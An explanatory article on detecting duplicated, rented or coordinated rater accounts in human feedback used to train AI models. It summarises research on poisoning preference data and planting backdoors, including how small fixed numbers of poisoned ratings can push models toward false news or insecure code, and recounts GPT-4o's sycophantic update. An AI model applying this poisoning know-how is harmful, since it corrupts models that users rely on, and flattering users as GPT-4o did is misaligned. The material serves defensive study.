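# Detecting Coordinated or Duplicated Raters in Human Feedback Used for Model Training

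## Who supplies the feedback that trains AI models, and why does it matter how many people they are?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' answers. A person, called a rater, marks an answer good or bad, or picks the better of two. Each recorded judgment is called a preference label. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that this method is used because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, but people find it fairly easy to tell a good answer from a bad one.

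Developers receive labels from accounts, and the number of accounts may differ from the number of people using them. One person can run twenty accounts, or three people can take turns on one. People with separate accounts can also agree beforehand what to choose, or all paste the question into the same chatbot. Detecting duplicated or coordinated raters means using the labels and any accompanying records to work out how many people are behind a set of accounts (the headcount) and whether those people judged independently.

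### From one comparison to a trained model

OpenAI used the standard procedure to train InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The feedback in this last step comes only from the reward model, so a mistake it learned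 from the raters can affect the language model's answers to prompts that no rater saw.

The link between labels and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as follows. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

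The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, and the formula predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/(1 + 0.368), or 0.73. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty over all labels.

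Each label shifts the gap between the two answers' scores in proportion to how surprising the label was, so here a vote for B shifts it 2.7 times as much as a vote for A. These shifts balance when the predicted probability equals the observed share of labels. If 100 labels compare these two answers and 60 choose A, the gap settles at ln(60/40), about 0.41. A real reward model rarely sees the same pair a hundred times, but it generalizes across similar answers, and the same balancing occurs. The formula doesn't account for who supplied each label, so twenty labels from one person count as much as one label each from twenty people.

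Some newer methods skip the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It replaces the scores in the formula with a measure of how much more likely the model has become to write each answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable instead of pairs, so it suits the thumbs-up button particularly well. In its basic form, neither method accounts for who gave the feedback.

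### Paid raters, product users and voters

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI, few enough for a research team to know. They gave the contractors a screening test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The work has since grown far beyond that scale. Projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document Cox obtained (*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 2026). Two of the contractors in that story worked for Mercor, which hires people for such work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that some of the work consists of reading real ChatGPT conversations.

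According to Lambert, a developer buying labels agrees on detailed instructions with a vendor and receives the labels in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a small contract of around $500,000. The vendor recruits and pays the workers, so it is the one in a position to know who they are. If each label comes with a worker number, the developer has to trust the vendor that two numbers mean two people. Outsiders can check even less because, as of 2026, Lambert writes, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

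Product users supply feedback without pay and mostly without thinking of it as training. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta on the heart reactions users leave on its chatbot's answers, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. The training set had a million examples, and hearts were oversampled so that a tenth of the examples had one. Each example included the conversation, the answer and whether it received a heart, but had no field for the user. Han and colleagues call such feedback "occasionally adversarial", but they kept the adversarial examples and relied on a separate safety reward model to counteract their influence.

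OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company has also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as a reward signal. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its workbench for developers, lists ratings and preference votes among the material that helps develop Google's machine learning technologies. Lambert notes that some applications use such clicks only to evaluate models, not to train them. When a company does train on clicks, it at least runs the service itself and can see the account and connection behind each one. But a free account shows little more than that somebody registered.

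The third source is the public voting site. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the same Bradley–Terry formula, and Arena's *FAQ* encourages people to vote as often as they like. Developers also train on the data. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, provides for sharing conversation data with the developers of unreleased models to help improve them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that 61.4% of Arena data went to proprietary developers. It also reports a controlled experiment in which raising the share of Arena data in a training mix from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%.

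Of the three groups, voters are the least identifiable to developers. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) reports about 53,000 votes from 19,000 network addresses in the project's first months. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of people, because hundreds of people at a university can share one address and a single phone can use several in a day. The 33,000 conversations released at that time included anonymized user IDs. For a later release of 140,000 conversations, LMArena (2025) lists a session ID among the key fields but no user ID. A session is one continuous conversation, which LMArena assumes comes from a single user, so someone who starts ten conversations appears as ten sessions. The longest session contains 118 votes.

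The site itself collects much more. Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists network addresses, device type, screen resolution and details from a Google login, and permits the company to pass personal information to AI developers. But the FAQ says that anything shared with a developer is de-identified. If Arena follows the FAQ, the developers who train on the votes cannot group them by person, though Arena, which does not do the training, could.

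### Four cases that look alike

Raters who work independently disagree on some questions. The InstructGPT contractors, for example, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If a developer finds a cluster of accounts that agree 95% of the time on the same kind of question, the higher agreement could have several quite different causes, and a response that suits one cause can do harm if the actual cause is another.

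The accounts may all belong to one person. Such accounts are often called sockpuppets, and their owner is a duplicated rater. Using them to gain influence is a Sybil attack, which *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (Mohaisen and Kim, 2013) defines as a single user acting as if she were many. But a paid worker who has run out of tasks on one account may open another just to get more work, and may judge honestly on both. The remedy is to merge the accounts and give their owner the weight of one person. Deleting the labels makes sense if the owner meant to poison the data, that is, to supply feedback in order to change what the model learns, but otherwise it discards a real opinion.

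Several people may also share one account, the reverse of one person running several. For example, a contractor might pass the screening test and then give the login to a cousin who never took it. The account's ratings would then mix two people's preferences and might look like the work of one careless rater. If staff at a labeling shop log in to whichever account is free, every account contains the same mixture of raters, so the accounts resemble each other much as one person's accounts would. Merging them would be a mistake because there may be more people than accounts. The developer needs to split the records by work session, if the logs allow it, and screen the people who skipped the test.

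The accounts may instead belong to separate people who follow a plan, in which case an identity check will correctly pass them all. Treating them as one person would be inaccurate, and unfair on questions where they judged for themselves. The developer can reasonably discount their agreement on the subject of the plan and leave the rest of their labels alone. This takes some care, because some coordination is part of the job. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for each task and ran a shared chat room so that contractors would apply the same standards.

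Finally, raters who have never met can copy the same source, such as a chatbot. Cox spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects who described colleagues using AI to do their rating work "all the time", and to one who had lost the job over it. The internal guidance in the same story instructs reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a person's work and not to rely on AI detection software, which it describes as unreliable. The evidence comes from a few anonymous contractors and some documents. It gives no rate and does not separate written critiques from preference labels, but it establishes that the practice occurs and that employers dismiss people for it. Searching for fake identities or for contact between raters does not detect this kind of copying. Merging the accounts does little to help, because the chatbot's opinion would stay in the data under a human name. Correcting the data requires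 removing the copied labels and having people make the judgments again.

### Why the number of people matters

Another contractor told Cox of deliberately choosing the worst answers to sabotage training, but wondered whether it made any difference when hundreds of other people were also rating. The standard argument for using many raters is that the others will outweigh a bad one, but this holds only if raters' errors are independent.

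A label can be modeled as the true quality of an answer plus the rater's own error, which has a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. If 100 people err independently, some too high and some too low, their errors largely cancel and the average is off by about σ/√100, or a tenth of σ. But if 100 accounts supply equal numbers of labels and one person owns 20 of them, that person's error enters the average 20 times in the same direction, so the repeated errors don't cancel one another.

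The effective number of people measures the loss. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of the labels that each person supplied. The owner of the 20 accounts has a share of 0.2 and each of the other 80 people a share of 0.01, which gives

1 / (0.2² + 80 × 0.01²) = 1 / 0.048, or about 21.

The 100 accounts belong to 81 people, but their average is only as reliable as an average over 21 people with equal shares. Its typical error is 0.22σ, more than double what it would be if each account belonged to a different person, and one person contributes five-sixths of the variance. The headcount alone misses most of this loss of reliability, because a drop from 100 to 81 seems minor.

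The calculation does assume that a person's errors repeat in full from label to label. They don't, quite. Slips of attention vary and cancel out even within one person's work, whereas a taste for long answers stays. If ρ is the part of the error variance that belongs to the person, n the total number of labels and N the effective number of people, the variance of the average is

σ² × ((1 − ρ)/n + ρ/N).

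More labels shrink the first term, but the second shrinks only with more people or a more even spread of labels among them. With 50 labels from each of the 100 accounts and a modest ρ of 0.2, the variance is still four and a half times what it would be with 100 separate people.

For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled these comparisons together and treated them as separate evidence, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they had to process all the comparisons from one prompt as a unit. They also divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of contractors in the group left out with 69.6%. So part of what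 a reward model learns is specific to the people who supplied its feedback, though that part was not large in this small, screened and carefully instructed team.

Deliberate voting with duplicate accounts does more harm than accidental duplication. Suppose the 80 people with one account each split 48 to 32 in favor of A in the earlier example, which again gives a gap of 0.41. If the owner of the other 20 accounts always votes for B, the count becomes 48 to 52, the gap falls to −0.08, and training now favors answers like B. If that person were counted only once, the gap would fall only to 0.37.

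Feedback is easier to manipulate when few users give it. Mohaisen and Kim give the example of a recommendation system in which no more than about 1% of users vote on any one item, so an attacker can outvote them by creating one more fake identity than there are voters. Meta's hearts are even rarer, at roughly a thousand per million messages, so a person who added a hundred would supply one in eleven. A person's influence depends on their share of the feedback on a given kind of answer, so a large user base offers little protection.

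The effective number of people also has a limit, which the table shows by comparing the four cases. Each case has 100 accounts with equal numbers of labels, and the only difference is who or what determines the labels from 20 of them. The last column uses the same formula but counts accounts that follow a common plan or copy the same chatbot as a single judge.

| Behind 20 of the 100 accounts | Headcount | Effective number of people | Effective number of judges |
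|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent people | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One person | 81 | 21 | 21 |
| Three people taking equal turns on each account, 60 in all | 140 | 115 | 115 |
| 20 people following one plan | 100 | 100 | 21 |
| 20 people copying one chatbot | 100 | 100 | 21 |

A perfect record of who owns which account would correct the second and third rows and leave the last two untouched.

Ratings can also be dependent without a plan or a common source. If many people share a leaning, averaging more of their votes does not remove it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model began to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after its release. The company thinks that several changes contributed, and that user feedback probably amplified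 the shift because it can favor agreeable answers. Nobody has suggested that fake accounts were involved.

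## Does this happen, and how much can a few people change a model?

In the GPT-4o case, ordinary users' ratings probably helped change a commercial model without anyone intending it. Deliberate abuse is harder to document because the companies that hold the records rarely publish them. Journalists have established that raters use chatbots for their work and that people rent and sell rating accounts, but their reports include no measurements of how often either happens. No public record shows anyone deliberately changing a commercial model through ratings. The evidence on how much a few people could change a model comes from experiments on small models.

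### Evidence from the labeling industry

The evidence is strongest for raters' use of AI, because it comes from workers, internal documents and an employer. Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two reported dismissals, and the contractor who had lost the job shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

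The closest thing to a rate of chatbot use among raters is one contractor's remark that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", which could mean 1% or 20%. Reviewers look for repetitive words, chatbot-style punctuation and very fast work. These signs help with written critiques, but a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and clicks its choice leaves no words or punctuation to examine. Dismissals therefore probably understate how often raters copy preference labels in particular.

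People also rent accounts to one another. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, describes this trade in the most detail. It focuses on Outlier, a labeling platform owned by Scale AI, but Facebook groups also offered accounts on other platforms, including Prolific. Outlier pays according to the worker's country, so an account registered in Spain or Canada is worth more than one registered in Kenya or India.

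The reporters first posed as a Spanish resident. A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account in the resident's name, and connected through a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from a private home elsewhere. Outlier sent a message to the Spanish phone and then asked for a photo ID. The reporters stopped there. If they had continued, the ID would have belonged to a real Spanish resident who never intended to do the work.

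The reporters then posed as an account owner and advertised for workers, offering them 40% of the earnings. They spoke to six people from Kenya. One showed them a Canadian account he had worked on the week before and said its owner gave him half the pay. Another said he managed a team of workers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If that is true, Outlier detects some of this activity, but even if it correctly found that one man controlled all 40 accounts, it could not tell from that how many people had done the rating. Families share accounts too, with each member working when they have time.

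Sellers have reasons to exaggerate. One claimed to obtain ten new accounts a day, and another took $100 from the reporters and never handed over an account. Advertisements are therefore a poor measure of how many rented accounts are in use. The same caution applies to the 100 or more Facebook groups that a Business Insider investigation found selling access to real and fake accounts. According to Briefly's *AI training is booming*, which quotes the investigation, Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters alerted it. The investigation also cited internal documents showing that Scale AI had fought fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years. Those documents are better evidence than the advertisements because they come from the company dealing with the problem.

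Inc. magazine obtained other internal documents about a Scale AI program that trained Google's models between March 2023 and April 2024. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, they describe workers submitting gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Former contractors said some workers who were caught came back by using a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from. A former manager recalled receiving 800 "spammers" in one team. Scale AI disputes the story and says it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything. The documents cover all of the program's work, so they don't show how many bad preference labels, if any, reached Google.

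Most of the people in these reports wanted money, not to change a model's answers. For example, someone who rents an account to earn a Canadian wage has no reason to favor any particular answer. Their labels may be careless or come from an unscreened person, but they will not all push the model toward one false claim. The exception is the contractor who told Cox they chose the worst answers on purpose. That person had worked on several companies' models and sometimes chose at random, and there is no evidence that this affected the models.

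Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of users spoiling a commercial chatbot. According to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), the company shut it down after 16 hours in 2016 because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets. Those users influenced Tay by talking to it, not by rating its answers. Manipulating votes on a public leaderboard changes a ranking directly, but it changes a model only if a developer trains on the votes.

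### What one user's ratings can do

In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT tested whether someone with no more access than an ordinary chatbot user could poison a model. The user chooses what to ask and whether to rate the answer up or down, but the model writes the answer. An attacker can therefore reward a falsehood only if the model produces it, but can ask questions that make this more likely. With the researchers' prompts, the share of attempts that produced the intended falsehood ranged from 43% for GPT-5 to 68% for the small open model Zephyr. The simulated attacker rated those answers up and the correct ones down.

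Hillel and colleagues then trained two open models with 7 billion parameters, Zephyr and Qwen 2.5, and based their main results on Zephyr. The standard training set of 2,000 examples combined 200 poisoned ones with 1,800 from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' feedback. Most experiments used KTO, which trains a model on single answers marked good or bad. The poisoned ratings promoted claims about invented entities (such as a nonexistent animal), false financial news, or code that skips a standard security check.

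After training, the researchers tested the model by asking it to choose between a correct and a poisoned answer, and by asking it open questions and having GPT-4o judge the replies. The table gives the results with 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000.

| What the ratings promoted | Training method | Poisoned option chosen, out of two | Poisoned answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities | KTO | 5% before, 51% or 65% after, depending on the version of the attack | No clear change |
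| False financial news | KTO | 34% before, 81% after | No clear change |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% after | 60% after |
| Invented entities | DPO | 11% after | 5% after |

The rise from 5% to 51% is large, but 51% is about what guessing between two options would produce. The ratings in that version of the attack seem to have removed the model's confidence in the right answer without making it confident in the wrong one. The news result is clearer, since 81% is well above chance. Hillel and colleagues also mixed 100 poisoned examples about the news with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% for the untouched model.

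People rarely give a chatbot two options, though, and the answers to open questions about invented entities barely changed, as did the answers about news, even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 of 10,000 examples poisoned, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. No service would receive half of its feedback from one attacker, so on this evidence a user with a rating button can't easily train a model to give a new fact in answer to an open question.

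Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of answers to open coding questions after only 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write such code, so the ratings only had to make an existing behavior more common. If they are right, ratings can change a model's habits more easily than its knowledge, which would be consistent with GPT-4o's flattery.

The effect was also much smaller under DPO, which learns from pairs of answers (11%, compared with 51%), although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable. Their wording leaves it unclear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similarly limited effect when 10% of the pairs used for DPO favored answers that were negative about AI. Two models learned to prefer the negative answer in nearly all of those pairs,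 but this carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. This may be because DPO trains on the difference between two answers, so a model can satisfy it by making the rejected answer less likely, without becoming likely to write the preferred one.

DPO gives much less protection against an attacker who can choose the pairs. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports an attack meant to make models that answer questions about images give misleading answers about how healthy junk food is. With 2% of preferences poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% and 87% of the time on two models and 48.5% on a third. The attacker selected the pairs that scored highest on a measure of how far they would shift the model's preferences, which a user with a thumbs-up button cannot do.

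Access made a similar difference in the MIT experiments. When Hillel and colleagues put the same number of poisoned examples as before directly into the training set, instead of getting the model to produce them, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of two-option tests and gave it in 93% of open answers. A contractor whose job includes writing or editing answers has nearly this kind of access, so a dishonest contractor could probably do more damage per label than a dishonest user. But the vendor knows whom it hired, unless the contractor has rented out the account.

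The experiments leave out any defenses a company might have, and they use models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They also don't test whether one person could submit 200 coordinated ratings without attracting attention. Still, the lack of a public case is weak reassurance, because the poisoned models scored about the same as before on a general knowledge benchmark (62.9% against 63.2% in the experiment with direct access). A developer who relied on such benchmarks would not notice the poisoning.

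### Why the number of bad labels can matter more than their share

In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr poisoned the preference data used to train a reward model, and in 2024 Tingchen Fu and colleagues published PoisonBench, a set of tests for attacks on preference learning. This work showed that poisoned feedback could corrupt a model. But Hillel and colleagues point out that studies of preference poisoning typically let the attacker control both the question and the answer. Earlier research also often described an attack by the percentage of the data that the attacker controlled, which is easy to misread. If an attack works with 5% of a small dataset, an attacker would not necessarily need 50,000 bad labels to poison a dataset of a million.

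Later experiments contradict that conclusion for some kinds of attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with proportionally more text for the larger ones. They inserted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a particular phrase, called the trigger. A hidden response like this is called a backdoor. At every size, 250 documents were enough to create it and 100 were not, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

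They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor's success. All of these experiments used written examples instead of ratings, so a developer can't use them to estimate how many thumbs-up clicks would be dangerous. Hillel and colleagues, who studied ratings, also found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

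The reason is easiest to see in the Bradley–Terry formula. When all the labels compare the same two answers, each honest label pushes directly against each dishonest one, so only their shares matter. But most honest feedback concerns other subjects. Suppose an attacker supplies b labels in favor of a false claim about an obscure animal. Honest users supply n labels, of which a fraction q concern that animal and favor the truth. If labels on other subjects have no effect, the reward model's probability of preferring the false answer settles at

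b / (b + qn).

Suppose there are 200 bad labels and one honest label in a thousand concerns the animal. Among 10,000 honest labels, 10 are relevant, and the probability is 200/210, or 0.95. Among a million, 1,000 are relevant, and the probability falls to 200/1,200, or 0.17. Only the honest labels on the same subject dilute the bad ones. If nobody else asks about the animal, q is zero and no amount of feedback about recipes or tax law will help. Backdoors are designed to have this property, since they use a trigger that honest people don't type.

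The formula describes where the scores settle if training continues long enough, and by itself it implies that a single bad label is enough to make the model prefer a false answer on a subject nobody else rates. In practice, the attacker needs more labels than that. A model that gives the false answer a probability of 5% starts with a gap of ln(95/5), about 2.9, in favor of the truth, and each label closes only a little of that gap. The number of labels needed to close it stays roughly the same however many unrelated labels come in between.

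Further honest training can weaken an attack, even when the new labels cover other subjects, because a model uses the same parameters for everything it does. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, one of their backdoors slowly faded. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a stronger effect. Poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning examples created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, and a later round of DPO on clean preferences disabled it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack's ability to survive such changes its persistence. A developer who regularly retrains on fresh feedback may remove some poison without detecting it.

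Adding clean data can also strengthen the influence of a small set of tainted data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, always for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and continued to use English for everyone else. Their explanation is that the ordinary lists provided a contrast, which linked the unusual signal in the data to the name rather than to the task.

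A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a model trained on 600 examples of outdated bird names, mixed with modern ones, answered like a person from the 19th century 77% of the time. With only 100 outdated examples in a training set of the same size, the rate was 8%. They did not test ratings. If the effect extends to ratings, a developer could train a test model on a suspicious account's labels alone, see nothing unusual, and wrongly clear the account.

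These results affect how a developer should use the effective number of people. In the diluted news experiment, suppose one person supplied the 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 other people supplied one ordinary rating each. The effective number of people is then

1 / ((100/10,100)² + 10,000 × (1/10,100)²), or about 5,100.

The attack succeeded 73% of the time, even though that looks like an ample number of independent people. The attacker may have been the only rater on the subject of the false headline. A developer can detect this only by repeating the calculation for each subject, which requires a way to sort labels by subject and leaves many groups with few labels.

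Limits on individual influence have the same problem if they are set as percentages. A 1% limit would let one person contribute 10,000 labels to a set of a million, 50 times as many as in the standard MIT experiment. A fixed limit per subject is more protective. If each person could supply at most 20 labels on a subject, an attacker who needed 200 would have to recruit nine helpers or open nine more accounts. The limit therefore depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same person, and it would not stop ten people working together. It would also restrict honest specialists, who might rate 20 answers about one disease in a morning.

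Hillel and colleagues used 200 in their standard setup, but 100 were enough in the news experiment, so 200 is not a safe threshold to build a rule around. The number needed probably varies with the model, the training method and how close the model already is to the behavior the attacker wants. A developer would have to measure it by planting known bad labels in a copy of its own feedback data and training on the result.

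## Can a person be recognised from the way they rate?

A developer who wants to limit each person's influence may have only the judgments, without names or network addresses. Raters do have individual habits. For example, one prefers short answers, while another forgives small errors but not rudeness. A model trained on someone's past labels can therefore predict their next ones somewhat better than a model that treats everyone alike. But predicting a known person's labels, identifying the author of a text, and deciding whether two accounts have the same owner are three different tasks.

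Most of the evidence concerns prediction and authorship. The closest tests of linking accounts used film ratings and forum posts, not judgments of AI answers. Measurements of people's consistency suggest that linking two accounts from preference labels alone would require far more judgments in common than raters usually have.

### How much one shared judgment reveals

The easiest case is two accounts that judged the same pairs of answers, because the developer can count how often they agree. The same-person likelihood ratio turns that count into evidence. It is how many times more probable the labels are if one person owns both accounts than if two people do:

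L = P(labels if one person owns both accounts) / P(labels if two people own them).

Multiplying the odds the developer started with by L gives the new odds. Suppose a person who sees the same comparison again repeats their earlier choice with probability s, and two strangers agree with probability d. Each agreement then multiplies the odds by s/d, and each disagreement by (1 − s)/(1 − d). If the items are independent and the accounts agree on a of k items,

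L = (s/d)^a × ((1 − s)/(1 − d))^(k − a).

As an illustration, take s = 0.85 and d = 0.70. An agreement multiplies the odds by 1.21, and a disagreement halves them. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so it is convenient to count evidence in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. One nat multiplies the odds by 2.72. If the accounts do belong to one person, each shared item contributes on average

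0.85 × ln(0.85/0.70) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.30) = 0.061 nats.

A realistic number of labels per rater is 67, the median number of comparisons made by the 3,603 raters in Community Alignment, a public preference dataset from Meta (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). If two accounts had all 67 comparisons in common, the evidence would come to 4.1 nats and multiply the odds by about 60.

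If an account has one twin among the 3,602 others, the odds that any particular account is the twin start at 1 to 3,601, and a ratio of 60 raises them only to 1 to 60. One person's two accounts would typically agree on 57 of the 67 items. Only about 0.35% of strangers would agree that often, but that is about 13 of the 3,601 strangers, and they would match as well as the real twin. Reaching even odds takes about 134 shared items on average, and reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes about 210. The result also depends on luck, since the ratio falls from about 60 to 4 if the two accounts agree on 54 items instead of 57.

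Measured rates of self-agreement vary widely, and 85% is toward the high end. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had 16 crowd workers label 50 items on each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The workers agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time and with one another 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked items that earlier raters disagreed on, so ordinary items would probably raise both figures. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people judged 75 pairs of AI answers again after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first found one answer much better and 58.6% where they had found it only slightly better. *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) reports 90.5% self-consistency in a small comparison task with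 detailed written rules. Such rules tend to make strangers agree more too, and the evidence that two sets of ratings came from the same person depends on the gap between self-agreement and agreement with others.

The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as the gap narrows. Its last row describes two people with similar tastes or training, who agree more often than strangers do.

| Case | Agreement with self | Agreement with the other person | Nats per shared item | Effect of 67 items on the odds | Items for even odds among 3,603 accounts |
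|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates | 85% | 70% | 0.061 | × 60 | 134 |
| Rates from Abercrombie and colleagues | 74.2% | 66.7% | 0.013 | × 2.4 | about 620 |
| Assumed rates, like-minded people | 85% | 80% | 0.008 | × 1.8 | about 980 |

People who think alike are the most likely to be falsely merged. If two colleagues agree on 54 of 67 items (about 80%), a developer who assumes that separate people agree 70% of the time will get a ratio of 4 in favor of a single owner.

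When two accounts agree on an unusual choice, that is much stronger evidence that they belong to the same person than agreement on a popular one. Suppose only 5% of people prefer answer B in some comparison, and someone who chose B once would choose it again 60% of the time. Two strangers both choose B with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, while one person rating twice chooses B both times with probability 0.05 × 0.60, or 0.03. A shared vote for B therefore multiplies the odds that the accounts belong to one person by 12, while a shared vote for the popular answer multiplies them by only 1.03. Scoring each item separately uses this information, which a simple count of agreements ignores. But two people can also make the same unusual choice because they have the same profession or use the same chatbot.

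Two accounts can agree more often than one person would agree with themselves. Someone who repeats 85% of their choices would match themselves on 64 or more of 67 items less than 1% of the time, unless they remembered or copied their earlier answers. Yet the formula gives a ratio of about 31,000 in favor of one owner, because it considers only two explanations, one person or two independent people. When two accounts agree on 95% of their items, a script or a common source may explain the labels better than either of these.

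All these calculations assume 67 shared items, but real raters share far fewer. In Community Alignment, the researchers supplied the opening prompt of some conversations, and raters wrote every later prompt. The median rater had 26 conversations, so only about 26 of the 67 comparisons could start from a supplied prompt. Even if two accounts shared all 26, the assumed rates would multiply the odds by only 5. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. If two raters each drew 26 of those prompts at random, they would share a quarter of a prompt on average. The real overlap is probably larger among raters who share a language, and choosing among four answers, as these raters did, can reveal more than choosing between two. Even so, raters in Community Alignment share unusually many items. In PRISM, an earlier public dataset with 1,500 raters, only one person judged each prompt, so no two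 accounts share any items.

A developer could create the overlap by giving all raters the same comparisons. At the assumed rates, reaching even odds would take about twice as many shared comparisons as the median Community Alignment rater judged in total. The developer would still have to combine the evidence on separate pairs into one count of people.

### When the accounts judged different items

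If two accounts have no items in common, the developer has to predict what the owner of one would have chosen on the other's items. Annotator (rater) modeling makes this kind of prediction. Researchers developed much of it to keep majority votes from erasing minority opinions. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on the subject. A rater's profile can be a set of statistics, a separate part of a neural network, or a learned list of numbers.

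The oldest way to describe how a person rates is with statistics of their past labels. In a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, each item has a hidden true label, and each rater has a table of how often they give each label for each true label. For preference labels, a simpler statistic might be how often a rater picks the longer answer. Two accounts with one owner should have similar statistics, but so will many accounts with different owners. With 67 labels, an observed rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 59% to 81%, and a large part of the workforce could fall within that range.

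A neural network can instead process every item through shared layers and then use a separate output layer for each rater. The shared layers turn item x into a representation h, and rater j's layer turns h into a probability for each label, p_j(label | h). To compare two accounts, the developer can check how well the first account's layer predicts the second account's labels. Each layer needs enough labels to train, so this design works poorly for thousands of raters with a few dozen labels each.

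Xu and Jurgens say that learning a vector for each rater scales better. Each rater gets a list of numbers, e_j, which is trained with the rest of the network, and one shared output layer combines it with the item to predict a label, p(label | h, e_j). If two accounts have nearly the same vector, the network predicts nearly the same labels for them. However, some methods pull raters with few labels toward the population average, so two new accounts can have similar vectors simply because the network has learned little about either.

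Comparing predictions is safer than comparing vectors. The developer builds a profile from account A and calculates, over account B's items,

L = product of P(B's label | item, A's profile) / P(B's label | item, raters in general).

This is the same-person likelihood ratio, computed from a model's predictions instead of counted agreements. Its value depends on how much a personal profile improves those predictions.

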